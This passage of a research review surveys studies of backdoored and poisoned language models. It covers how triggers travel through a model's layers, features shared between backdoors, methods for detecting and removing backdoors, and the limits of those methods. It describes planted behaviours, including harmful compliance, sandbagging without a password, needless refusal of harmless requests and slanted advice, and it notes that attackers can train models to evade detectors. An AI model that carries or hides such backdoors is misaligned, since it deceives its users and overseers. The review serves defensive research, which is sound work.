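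3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one component's activations with those saved from the first. The rest of the model then computes its output from the altered activations.

If French becomes more likely in the third run, the component carried some of the information that distinguishes the trigger from its replacement. Let S be the average score that the model gives to typical French tokens minus the average score it gives to typical English ones. The size of the effect is then

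recovery = (S patched − S without trigger) / (S with trigger − S without trigger)

If S is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 without it and 3.1 after patching, recovery is 4.0/6.4, or about 63%.

Researchers can also copy from the run without the trigger into the run with it. If the French disappears, the model needed that component. A component can pass the first test and fail this one, because other components may carry the same information.

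### Triggers that switch the language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used patching on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. In the poisoned texts, an English passage broke off at a three-word Latin phrase and continued in French, while a different phrase marked a switch to German.

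The researchers compared each real trigger with ten made-up Latin phrases of the same length. Patching whole layers showed that the models detect the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers, which in the largest model means within the first four to seven layers. The information then collects at the trigger's last token and is passed on from there.

They next patched one attention head at a time and listed the ten heads that did most to make a French or German continuation likely after the trigger. For comparison, they listed the ten heads that did most when there was no trigger and the preceding text was itself in French or German. To measure how far two such lists agree, they used the Jaccard index:

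J = (heads on both lists) / (heads on at least one list)

For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists of ten had five heads in common and contained 15 different heads, so J was 5/15, or 0.33. Across all three model sizes and both languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists of ten from the roughly 1,000 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model would share about 0.1 heads on average.

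Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers co-opt existing parts of the model. In their view, the poisoned data teach the model to recognise the trigger phrase, but the model produces French with much the same heads it uses for any French text. Italian and Spanish have no triggers but rely on many of the same heads, so the poisoned data did not create those heads. The head that mattered most for both the trigger and ordinary text also tended to produce similar activations after each in the same language, although their cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, where 1 means identical in direction.

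The overlap is too partial to settle the question, since between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. The cut-off at ten is a judgement call, and the Jaccard index doesn't account for the strength of each head's effect. Both lists also rank heads by their effect on the same outcome, the probability of a French or German token. A head that helps produce French near the end of the computation would therefore appear on both lists even if the trigger's signal had reached it by a completely new path.

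Removing the shared heads also gave mixed results. In German, it made the continuation much harder for the model to predict than removing random heads did, with or without the trigger. In French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. That is plausible, but it means the shared heads were not essential to the French backdoor in the models where it was studied most closely.

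### A detour through the middle layers

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail and found three stages.

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at its last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The heads seem to assemble each Latin word separately and then add the words together, which would explain why four other word orders worked at least 96% of the time. The reverse order worked only 70% of the time, and shuffling the pieces within the words mostly stopped the trigger from working.

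In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is hard to recognise as French. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell French text from English using the model's activations. The classifiers worked on ordinary French at every layer, but for much of the second half of the model they classified the triggered text as English. Overwriting the activations at the last position in any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still present.

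In the last layer, the MLP turns this signal into a preference for French tokens and accounts for about 62% of the effect. It appears to process signals from the trigger and from ordinary French in the same way. The trigger therefore seems to reuse the model's existing mechanism for this last step, although the path to it looks new.

It is uncertain how new the path is. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, but they could not find a stable direction for French to compare it with in the layers where the classifiers missed the signal. Their evidence is that the classifiers failed to detect the signal, and classifiers trained on 30 pairs of sentences may miss other ways of representing French.

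The results also depend on the replacement text. The researchers first replaced the trigger with random noise, as is common, but this made the model produce garbled output in six of the ten examples they read. Replacing it with common English words gave nearly the same results from layer 7 onwards. At layer 3, however, recovery was 47% with common words and 1% with noise, so exact percentages for early layers are not very reliable.

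In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used *sparse autoencoders* to break these signals into smaller pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a language or a topic.

Many features responded to the trigger almost perfectly, but most of them did not control the behaviour. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output identified the French trigger without error. Removing the trigger-related features found there did not affect the backdoor, which shows that a component that reacts to a trigger may have no part in causing the behaviour. In the residual stream, however, removing a set of features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to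 3%, and adding one of them made 89% of prompts without the trigger continue in French. These are the best results from a search over many settings.

French and German triggers also shared some features in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the 8-billion-parameter model, but shared none in the 1-billion-parameter model. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend in the attention heads, where the Jaccard index between the two triggers rose from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.43 in the largest. Larger models may therefore handle different triggers in more similar ways, but two triggers that both switch the language are a narrow test of this.

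### Features shared by different backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours in six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their triggers included odd phrases, a password and the mention of a country. All but one of the backdoors came from fine-tuning on poisoned data, and the researchers wrote the other directly into the parameters.

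To find the shared structure, the researchers gave the same triggered prompts to the original model and its backdoored version, and used a sparse autoencoder to list the ten features whose activity differed most. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B and kept the five features that appeared on at least two of the lists. Then they suppressed or amplified these features one at a time, including in backdoors not used to choose them. The table shows the strongest effect of any of the five.

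| Planted behaviour | Used to choose the features? | Fall in attack success when suppressed | Behaviour without the trigger when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | 98% | 72% |
| Replying with a fixed hostile phrase | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Answering only after a password | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Refusing harmless requests | No | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice when a country is mentioned | No | 81% | 78% |
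| Misjudging the sentiment of a text | No | 96% | 91% |
| The same, written into the parameters | No | 42% | 30% |

The password row is a special case because the trigger there restores normal behaviour. Amplifying a feature made the model answer without the password.

No single feature was responsible for all of this. The feature that nearly eliminated the sentiment backdoor reduced the success of the hostile phrase by only 8%. Picking the best of five features for each row also overstates the sharing. Each model has its own autoencoder with its own features, so the results in other models show that the procedure carries over, not that the same five features exist in every model.

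The researchers then blocked the shared features while fine-tuning models on poisoned data, so that a new backdoor could not easily use them. In Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 95% to 3% for harmful requests, from 89% to 2% for unsafe advice, and from 100% to about 9% for sentiment. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and in the smallest Gemma model, attack success for unsafe advice fell only from 32% to 29%.

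The evidence that the block leaves normal ability intact is limited. The researchers compared scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after fine-tuning with and without the block. The average was slightly higher with the block in the two Gemma models and the Llama model, for example 69.4% instead of 67.4% in the larger Gemma. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% either way, the score expected from guessing among four options, so any damage would not show up in their results. The comparison also left out Qwen3-8B, the model in which the researchers had chosen the five features.

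The shared features could also reflect fine-tuning in general. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a model fine-tuned on texts containing the trigger, but with normal answers, also learns to detect the trigger. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can't distinguish this from a backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues made this comparison, but the effects of suppressing and amplifying the features make it unlikely that fine-tuning alone explains their result.

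The second possible explanation is that the features are tied to the behaviours and have little to do with triggers. Four of the backdoors change whether the model complies with a request or refuses it, and models already have mechanisms for that decision. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that when a trigger makes a model refuse, a simple comparison of activations with and without the trigger largely measures refusal itself. In one Qwen model, the overlap with the activations for ordinary refusal was 0.73. This could account for much of the sharing, but not all of it, because the features also affected the sentiment backdoor.

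Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the five shared features act as a general switch between modes of behaviour, but these features had little effect on one backdoor they tested. It was a repeat of one of Betley's inductive backdoors, in which training examples dated 2027 favour Israeli dishes and the model then favours Israel in answers on unrelated topics when the date is 2027. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled that bias.

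### Reading a trigger from the changed weights

All of these methods require running the suspect model, and most also require knowing the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) presents a method that requires neither. It examines the capital-city models described earlier, in which an odd two-word phrase made the model agree with a user's wrong guess.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are the parameters that multiply its activations. If it has taught the model to watch for a certain token, then the weights that first process that token should have changed in a way that affects it more than others. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect to get the change ΔW. For each token in the vocabulary, it takes the list of numbers x that normally represents the token at that layer and computes

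salience = |ΔW · x|

which is how strongly the change acts on that token. Salience on its own is a poor guide, because any fine-tuning of the same original model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore asks how unusual each score is:

z = (salience − average among clean models) / (standard deviation among clean models)

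Suppose one token has a salience of 10, but its average among clean models is 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its z-score is only 0.5. A token with a salience of 6, a clean-model average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a z-score of 8 and is far more suspicious. The method takes each token's highest score in the early layers and reports the top-scoring token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

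In all 14 backdoored models, the reported token, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, was part of the trigger. The measure was fixed before it was tested on these trigger phrases. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger and appeared as often, but came with correct answers. The method picked the trigger over these decoys, so it was detecting more than a frequent phrase. This partly answers the objection about models that learn to recognize a trigger without having a backdoor.

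The user needs the suspect model's weights, the original model, and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of the original, which don't have to be trained on the same task. The 14 models had fewer than 400 million parameters, all learned the same artificial task, and an eighth of their training examples contained the trigger. It is unclear whether the method works on much larger models. An attacker who knows the measure can train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor.

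The trace in the weights is also separate from whatever makes the backdoor work. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, and the trigger could still be recovered from one model after its backdoor had stopped working. The result therefore shows that the model learned something specific about the trigger, but not how this produces the behaviour.

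### A new route or a borrowed one

Some studies emphasise what is abnormal in a backdoored model. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that certain attention heads focus unusually strongly on the same tokens when the trigger is present. Other studies emphasise what backdoors have in common. Some removal methods, such as the one in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), rely on different backdoors sharing a route through the model.

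Both pictures are partly right, because they describe different stages. Recognising the trigger must be at least partly new, since the Latin phrases had no connection with French or German until someone planted one. To produce the behaviour, the model probably reuses an ability it already has, if it has one. A few poisoned passages can teach a model when to use the French it knows, though they could hardly teach it the language. The remaining disagreement is about the stage in between. Kulumba's detour is the most direct evidence that a model poisoned during pretraining forms a new route there.

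That evidence comes from one family of models, one research group and one kind of behaviour. Another open family, Apertus, also has a planted German trigger, but it didn't work reliably in early tests by Antoun and colleagues. They suspect that the 50 planted conversations, each repeated twice, were too few. The experiments on shared features and changed weights cover more behaviours or more triggers, but they compare a fine-tuned model with a clean original, which may not exist when the poison is already in the pretraining data.

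To find what a learned trigger changes, researchers could pretrain three matched models from the same starting parameters. The first would be trained on the poisoned texts, the second on texts without the trigger, and the third on texts in which ordinary text follows the trigger. Parts that differ only in the first model would be good candidates for a new route created by the poisoning.

A more decisive test would remove the signal in the middle layers and check whether the trigger still works and whether the model can still write ordinary French. The trigger has a separate route if it alone fails, but borrows the route for ordinary French if both fail. Antoun disabled the trigger this way by removing residual-stream features, but Kulumba and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the trigger's signal can be separated from ordinary French.

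The same tests should cover behaviours that the model would not otherwise show. Language switching favours the idea that triggers reuse existing parts of the model, because a bilingual model changes language all the time. Running one exact command in the middle of a task, as Hu's agents did, may require the model to learn new parts for the output as well as for the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts, as their language triggers seem to.

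## Finding and removing poisoned correlations and triggers

A developer can deal with poison by searching the data before training, searching the model afterwards, or trying to remove a backdoor without learning its trigger. The third method may work if backdoors with the same purpose share parts of a model, as some of those in the previous section did. Someone who downloads a finished model can usually use only the last two.

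### Looking for outliers in the data

Some early defences look for poisoned examples that stand out from the rest. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry train a network on the suspect data, find the direction in which its internal features vary most among examples with the same label, and remove the examples that lie furthest out along it. They then train a new network on the remaining examples.

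This works if the poison causes most of the variation. Suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned ones lie at a distance D from the clean average. A poisoned share ε then adds

extra variance = ε · (1 − ε) · D²

With D = 10 and ε = 5%, the extra variance is 4.75, so the poisoned direction is obvious. With ε = 0.1%, the extra variance is only 0.1, which would be easy to miss because real features vary more in some directions than in others. A poison rate of 0.00016% was enough to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the poison would have to lie about 790 standard deviations away just to double the variance.

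The method also needs a label for each example, as does the z-score filter described earlier. It is therefore much better suited to a classification dataset with a fair amount of poison than to web text with very little.

### Testing suspected shortcuts by editing inputs

A developer can also look for the learned shortcut instead of the training examples that produced it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads samples of the training inputs, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a rule that a computer can check, such as whether the second sentence contains "never". The method then keeps the rules that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

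A pattern can predict a label without the classifier relying on it, so the next step tests the classifier itself. A language model edits inputs so that the rule no longer holds but the correct label stays the same. The researchers then measure

Δp = P(associated label | edited input) − P(associated label | original input)

If the classifier gave "contradiction" a probability of 80% before the edit and 65% after it, Δp is −15 percentage points, and the classifier was probably relying on the pattern.

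Ten patterns passed the statistical tests on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model with more pretraining, relied on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it. A developer who only counted words would have flagged this pattern and might have spent effort removing it needlessly.

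The rules can also help repair a model. On a dataset of online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava used them to balance the examples for retraining BERT's last layer. Its lowest accuracy on any combination of label and demographic group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Another repair method, applied to MNLI, raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test designed to expose reliance on word overlap. Neither method was the best on both tasks.

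All of these shortcuts arose naturally, so the experiments don't show how well the approach finds planted ones. The first step could miss a rare trigger because the language model reads only 5,000 examples. If 250 examples in a million contained the trigger, a random sample of that size would include about one. The method also misses shortcuts that nobody can write as a simple rule, such as a topic or a writing style.

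The edits are imperfect too. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. When an input contained several suspect patterns, the language model usually removed them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of any one pattern.

### Searching a model for its trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can try possible triggers and watch for bad behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to measure how well this works. They assume the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. The defender also has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison.

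The researchers fine-tuned six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, mostly on data that was 10% poisoned. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, calling harmful messages safe, answering everything in a bleak tone, and disparaging one particular person.

They used five kinds of trigger. The simplest was a single token, "pls", and another was a short phrase stating the year. A semantic trigger referred to Joe Biden in various ways in the poisoned examples, but by his plain name only in the test. For a style trigger, they rewrote requests in Gen Z slang. The last kind was a conversation about the targeted person, with no added words.

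The table summarises how the search methods did. The 28 cases are combinations of a model and an attack.

| Method | How it searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | Adds each of about 24,000 candidates to some 150 prompts and ranks them by attack success rate | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17 |
| Gradient-guided search, in three versions | Changes a short string step by step to make the behaviour more likely | Never found the trigger |
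| Look-up with a curvature test | Discards high-scoring candidates that don't suppress a measure of the model's normal behaviour | Removed most false hits and kept nearly all triggers, though the paper gives no counts |

The researchers made the look-up much easier by including the planted trigger among the candidates and inserting every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore measured whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, not whether they would think to try it. This matters little for a single-token trigger, because Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and trying them all takes only about five times as much work as this test. But there are over 16 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and testing each on 150 prompts would require about 2.5 trillion answers.

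The gradient-guided searches found strings that produced the bad behaviour, but these were ordinary *jailbreaks*, inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The look-up had the same problem. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a typical wrong candidate made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen classifier, the trigger ranked first, but this was meaningless because 97% of random candidates also changed the label. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

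Hughes and colleagues reasonably suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so being easy to jailbreak is weak evidence of poisoning.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

The curvature test tries to distinguish the two by looking inside the model. Let B measure how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusal. The researchers calculate how a small change in the input x would alter the influence of the parameters θ on B:

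M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

They call the largest singular value of this matrix σ₁. It is large when a request engages the refusal mechanism. If a trigger makes the model bypass that mechanism, σ₁ should fall, so they compare its value with and without each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(request with c) / σ₁(request without c)

Planted triggers tended to have low ratios, while most false hits stayed above 0.80. This would be a useful filter, but the evidence for it is limited. The paper gives 0.70 as the cut-off in its method but uses 0.80 for this result, and a defender needs to know in advance which cut-off to use.

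The test also showed that names other than the intended trigger can activate a semantic backdoor. In a model trained on references to Biden, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22 and attack success rates of up to 97%. A defender can therefore notice such a backdoor without guessing the exact name, but might misidentify its target.

Standard benchmarks revealed the backdoors less clearly. On average, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of matching models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%, falling in models that complied with harmful requests and rising in those with a planted slant. Detecting these differences requires a matching clean model, which the defender is assumed not to have.

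### Comparing a suspect with its imitation

Some methods require less knowledge of the attack but need a clean model for comparison. One is the method described in the previous section for reading a trigger from changed weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes another, in which the defender takes a public model they believe is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

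The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for disagreement. One measure adds up the differences in direction across all layers:

score(x) = Σ over layers of (1 − cos(h_imitation, h_suspect))

where h stands for a model's activations at the end of the prompt. The score is near 0 when the imitation is good.

The researchers tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. Each group covered a different subject or kind of request. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The table gives a ranking score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first. The last two columns show how far the models disagreed on prompts with the trigger and on near-misses, in standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts.

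| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score (random order) | Prompts with trigger | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 (0.18) | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Slants policy advice for users who claim to work for the government | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Gives a hostile reply after a deployment tag | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a fixed suffix | 0.85 (0.31) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
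| Does badly on tests unless given a password | 0.87 (0.17) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese political topics, in a DeepSeek model | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can't rely on the impressive figures for prompts that contain it. But disagreement is also higher on related prompts, which helps them. In the first row, general questions about Harry Potter scored high even though they didn't activate the backdoor, so someone reading the highest-scoring groups could guess what the trigger was about.

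Memorised arbitrary triggers, such as a random suffix or a password, have no related prompts, so the method can show that something is odd about a kind of request, but the defender can't use it to find the string. The high ranking score for the fixed suffix came from groups of harmful requests, and two clean models with different training might also disagree on such requests. The researchers think the disagreement was too concentrated to be ordinary, but they have no formal way to tell.

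They cite a complementary method by Bullwinkel and colleagues that tries to make a model reveal poisoned examples it has memorised. The method should suit arbitrary strings better, since the model has to memorise them. They tried it on one new backdoor and found only weak evidence.

An attacker might also train a model to hide the disagreement. When the researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the backdoor became less reliable, and they conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without losing the behaviour. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. In one run, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so a defender who read only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor still worked 48% of the time in that run, which may be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

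How much hiding a backdoor weakens it probably depends on the behaviour it triggers. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to stay close to the original model on ordinary inputs. Excluding the largest model tested, whose general ability collapsed, backdoors that changed the tone of answers still worked about 68% of the time. Those that disabled refusals worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this restriction.

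### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A defender who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger may still try to repair the model by *pruning* it, which means removing parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than ordinary abilities do. Hughes and colleagues found that removing half of the attention heads cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the models' scores on the MMLU exam by about a quarter. For backdoors that changed the tone of answers, removing 90% of the model reduced its exam score to chance and made the planted behaviour more common.

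In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared how different triggers change a model's activations when they make it comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the average changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Some of this similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar answers. But if the backdoors share a mechanism, training that removes one should damage the others.

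The researchers therefore planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew. They used 200 harmful requests containing the trigger, paired with compliant answers, and included refusals of ordinary harmful requests to preserve the model's safety training. Then they fine-tuned the model on 200 requests containing the trigger, paired with refusals. The defender never needs to know the attacker's trigger. The table shows the results for two models that already had a backdoor before the defence. Usefulness is a score out of 10 that another language model gave for ordinary answers.

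| Model | Unknown trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random string | 83.8% | 1.0% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 7.1% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentence structure | 77.8% | 2.0% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Mistral 7B | Random string | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Shakespearean style | 86.9% | 1.0% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
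| Mistral 7B | Sentence structure | 54.5% | 0.0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

A Qwen model gave results much like Llama's. Mistral lost about a tenth of its usefulness when the researchers planted the known backdoor after the original fine-tuning, but none when they planted it during that fine-tuning. They measured each success rate on 99 harmful requests, so 1.0% is one request, and they counted any answer without a recognised refusal phrase as a success.

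Simply training the Llama model on refusals was much less effective, leaving attack success rates of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% for the three triggers. But those refusals were responses to requests without any added text, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of planting a backdoor from the benefit of training the model to refuse requests that contain something odd.

The defender has to guess the attacker's purpose. Iwahana and colleagues found that planting and removing a backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. A defender could plant several known backdoors with different purposes, but that would take more work and might make the model less useful. The researchers didn't test the defence against attackers who design a backdoor to resist it.

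### Defensive poisoning during training

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) use a similar idea without guessing the attacker's purpose. A developer has instruction data that may be poisoned, and replaces 4% of it with examples in which four made-up triggers each lead to a meaningless sequence of words. During training, the model partly merges these backdoors with the attacker's. The attacker's trigger then sometimes produces the developer's meaningless words, and the developer's triggers sometimes produce the attacker's behaviour.

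In the second stage, the developer takes 128 examples known to be clean and fine-tunes the model with the loss

loss = L(normal answer) − λ · log σ( P(normal answer | developer's trigger) / P(planted answer | developer's trigger) )

The first term is the usual loss on inputs without a trigger. The second rewards the model for making the normal answer more likely than the planted one when the developer's trigger is present. Here σ is the logistic function and λ is 0.1.

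The next table shows results for a backdoor that made models abusive. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary instructions that the tested model followed correctly, as judged by a stronger model.

| Model | Attacker's trigger | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with defence |
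|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Rare token | 83.5% | 0.9% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Sentence structure | 96.3% | 0.0% | 56.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 0.5% | 50.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Rewriting by GPT-4o | 83.5% | 0.0% | 42.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Rare token | 48.6% | 0.5% | 84.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Sentence structure | 87.6% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 78.0% |
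| Qwen3 8B | Fixed sentence | 82.1% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Rewriting by GPT-4o | 60.6% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 76.6% |

Fine-tuning the Llama model on the 128 clean examples alone left attack success rates of 80% to 95% for three of the four triggers, so the defence adds a lot beyond clean fine-tuning. However, it doesn't fully restore the model's ability to follow instructions. A Qwen model trained without any poison followed 90.4% of the instructions, 9 to 14 percentage points more than the defended Qwen models.

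The defense's success depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. In a smaller Qwen model, four triggers reduced attack success to 0.5% or less for every attack. With six, the attacks succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time, and clean accuracy was also lower. With only one, the sentence-structure attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to respond to anything unusual.

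The researchers could see that six triggers were too many because they knew the attacker's trigger and could test it. A developer who doesn't know that trigger can check that their own triggers have stopped working, but can't tell from this whether the attacker's has.

The two studies also have conflicting results on whether the known backdoor has to resemble the unknown one. Iwahana's defence failed when the purposes differed, whereas Kim and Lee's meaningless words helped to remove abuse and, in other tests, needless refusals. Kim and Lee trained both kinds of backdoor together on a large amount of poisoned data, which may have made the model more likely to merge them. It isn't clear that the same would happen with a backdoor learned from a few hundred documents in pretraining.

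### When removing one trigger removes others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* measures this carry-over directly by training the eight-backdoor models mentioned earlier to ignore one trigger at a time. In each run, 1% of the training texts contained that trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. After 20 training steps, the researchers tested the other seven backdoors.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger for German, or either of the triggers for upper and lower case, also suppressed the switch to French. Removing a trigger that made the model print a fixed sentence left the French backdoor almost intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors stayed near full strength when the researchers targeted backdoors of other kinds. Training for the same number of steps on clean text had no effect on any of the backdoors, which fits the slow decay under clean training described earlier.

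The repairs hardly changed the model's general ability. The backdoored Llama model scored 62.6% on the MMLU exam, and the repaired versions scored between 62.1% and 62.7%. On two other benchmarks, the repaired versions scored about the same as the backdoored model or slightly higher.

To explain why some removals carried over, the researchers compared the changes that each removal made inside the model. For each component, such as an attention head, they measured how much its activations changed on texts containing trigger b. They then computed

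distance = Σ over components of |change when removing a − change when removing b|

Removing backdoor a weakened backdoor b more when this distance was smaller, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. Backdoor b stayed strong until the distance fell below a certain level, then collapsed. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism, but a defender can't use the distance as a test, because calculating it requires texts that contain trigger b.

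The models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three words, since all eight triggers had that form. In one follow-up, the researchers replaced a three-word trigger with a row of owl emojis. Removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors. It could also mean that the form of the trigger matters, which would be a problem for a defender who has to guess the trigger.

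### Whether unlearning still fails

These repairs seem to contradict *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, machine unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, using less computation than retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical algorithms on image classifiers and language models. Even with a fairly large amount of computation, the algorithms failed to remove the effects of poisoning attacks, including some that lowered general performance and some that targeted particular inputs.

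The finding still holds for the methods and attacks it covered. The 2026 repairs teach a model to respond normally when a trigger is present, rather than making it forget examples, and this training happens to affect other triggers. A mislabelled picture or a false claim about a drug has no trigger, so the same approach doesn't apply. The developer would have to know which answers were wrong and correct them.

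Still, developers can sometimes undo poisoning without complete retraining, and the 2024 paper does not show otherwise. If the developer knows a backdoor's trigger, brief training can disable the backdoor with little harm to the model's other abilities. The newer experiments show that this sometimes works for unknown triggers too, at least in models with up to about 8 billion parameters and fairly heavy poisoning.

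The 2026 studies also apply an easier standard. They count a repair as successful when the trigger stops working, whereas unlearning aims for a model that shows no effect of the poison at all. A repair can meet the first standard but not the second, as in the model whose weights still revealed its trigger after the backdoor had stopped working. It isn't known how easily further training would bring such a backdoor back.

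### Planted and natural features can look identical

Two theoretical results limit what any detector can do. The first is that poisoned data can be identical to clean data. In the earlier spam example, someone with a grudge marked messages naming a small bank as spam. If swindlers had really been impersonating the bank and users had correctly reported their messages, the dataset could have been the same. A detector given only the dataset must return the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

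*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a planted feature from a natural one without assumptions about what natural data look like. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption, even if it is unstated. Spectral signatures rely on poisoned examples forming a distant group, and activation matching relies on ordinary prompts not containing the trigger. The paper instead assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Roughly, adding one more example with that feature changes the predictions for other such examples more than it would for any other feature. The paper derives a detection method that provably works if this assumption is true.

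The result doesn't rule out detection with outside information. A developer could check who submitted the messages or ask the bank. It also doesn't prevent them from removing a harmful shortcut without knowing where it came from. The editing test in *UNMASK* measures whether a classifier relies on a cue that shouldn't affect its output, regardless of whether someone planted the cue. The developer still has to know which cues shouldn't matter, and in the bank's case they can't learn that from the data.

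### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The second result is about the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who controls the whole training process, such as a company that trains models for customers. It describes two kinds of backdoor.

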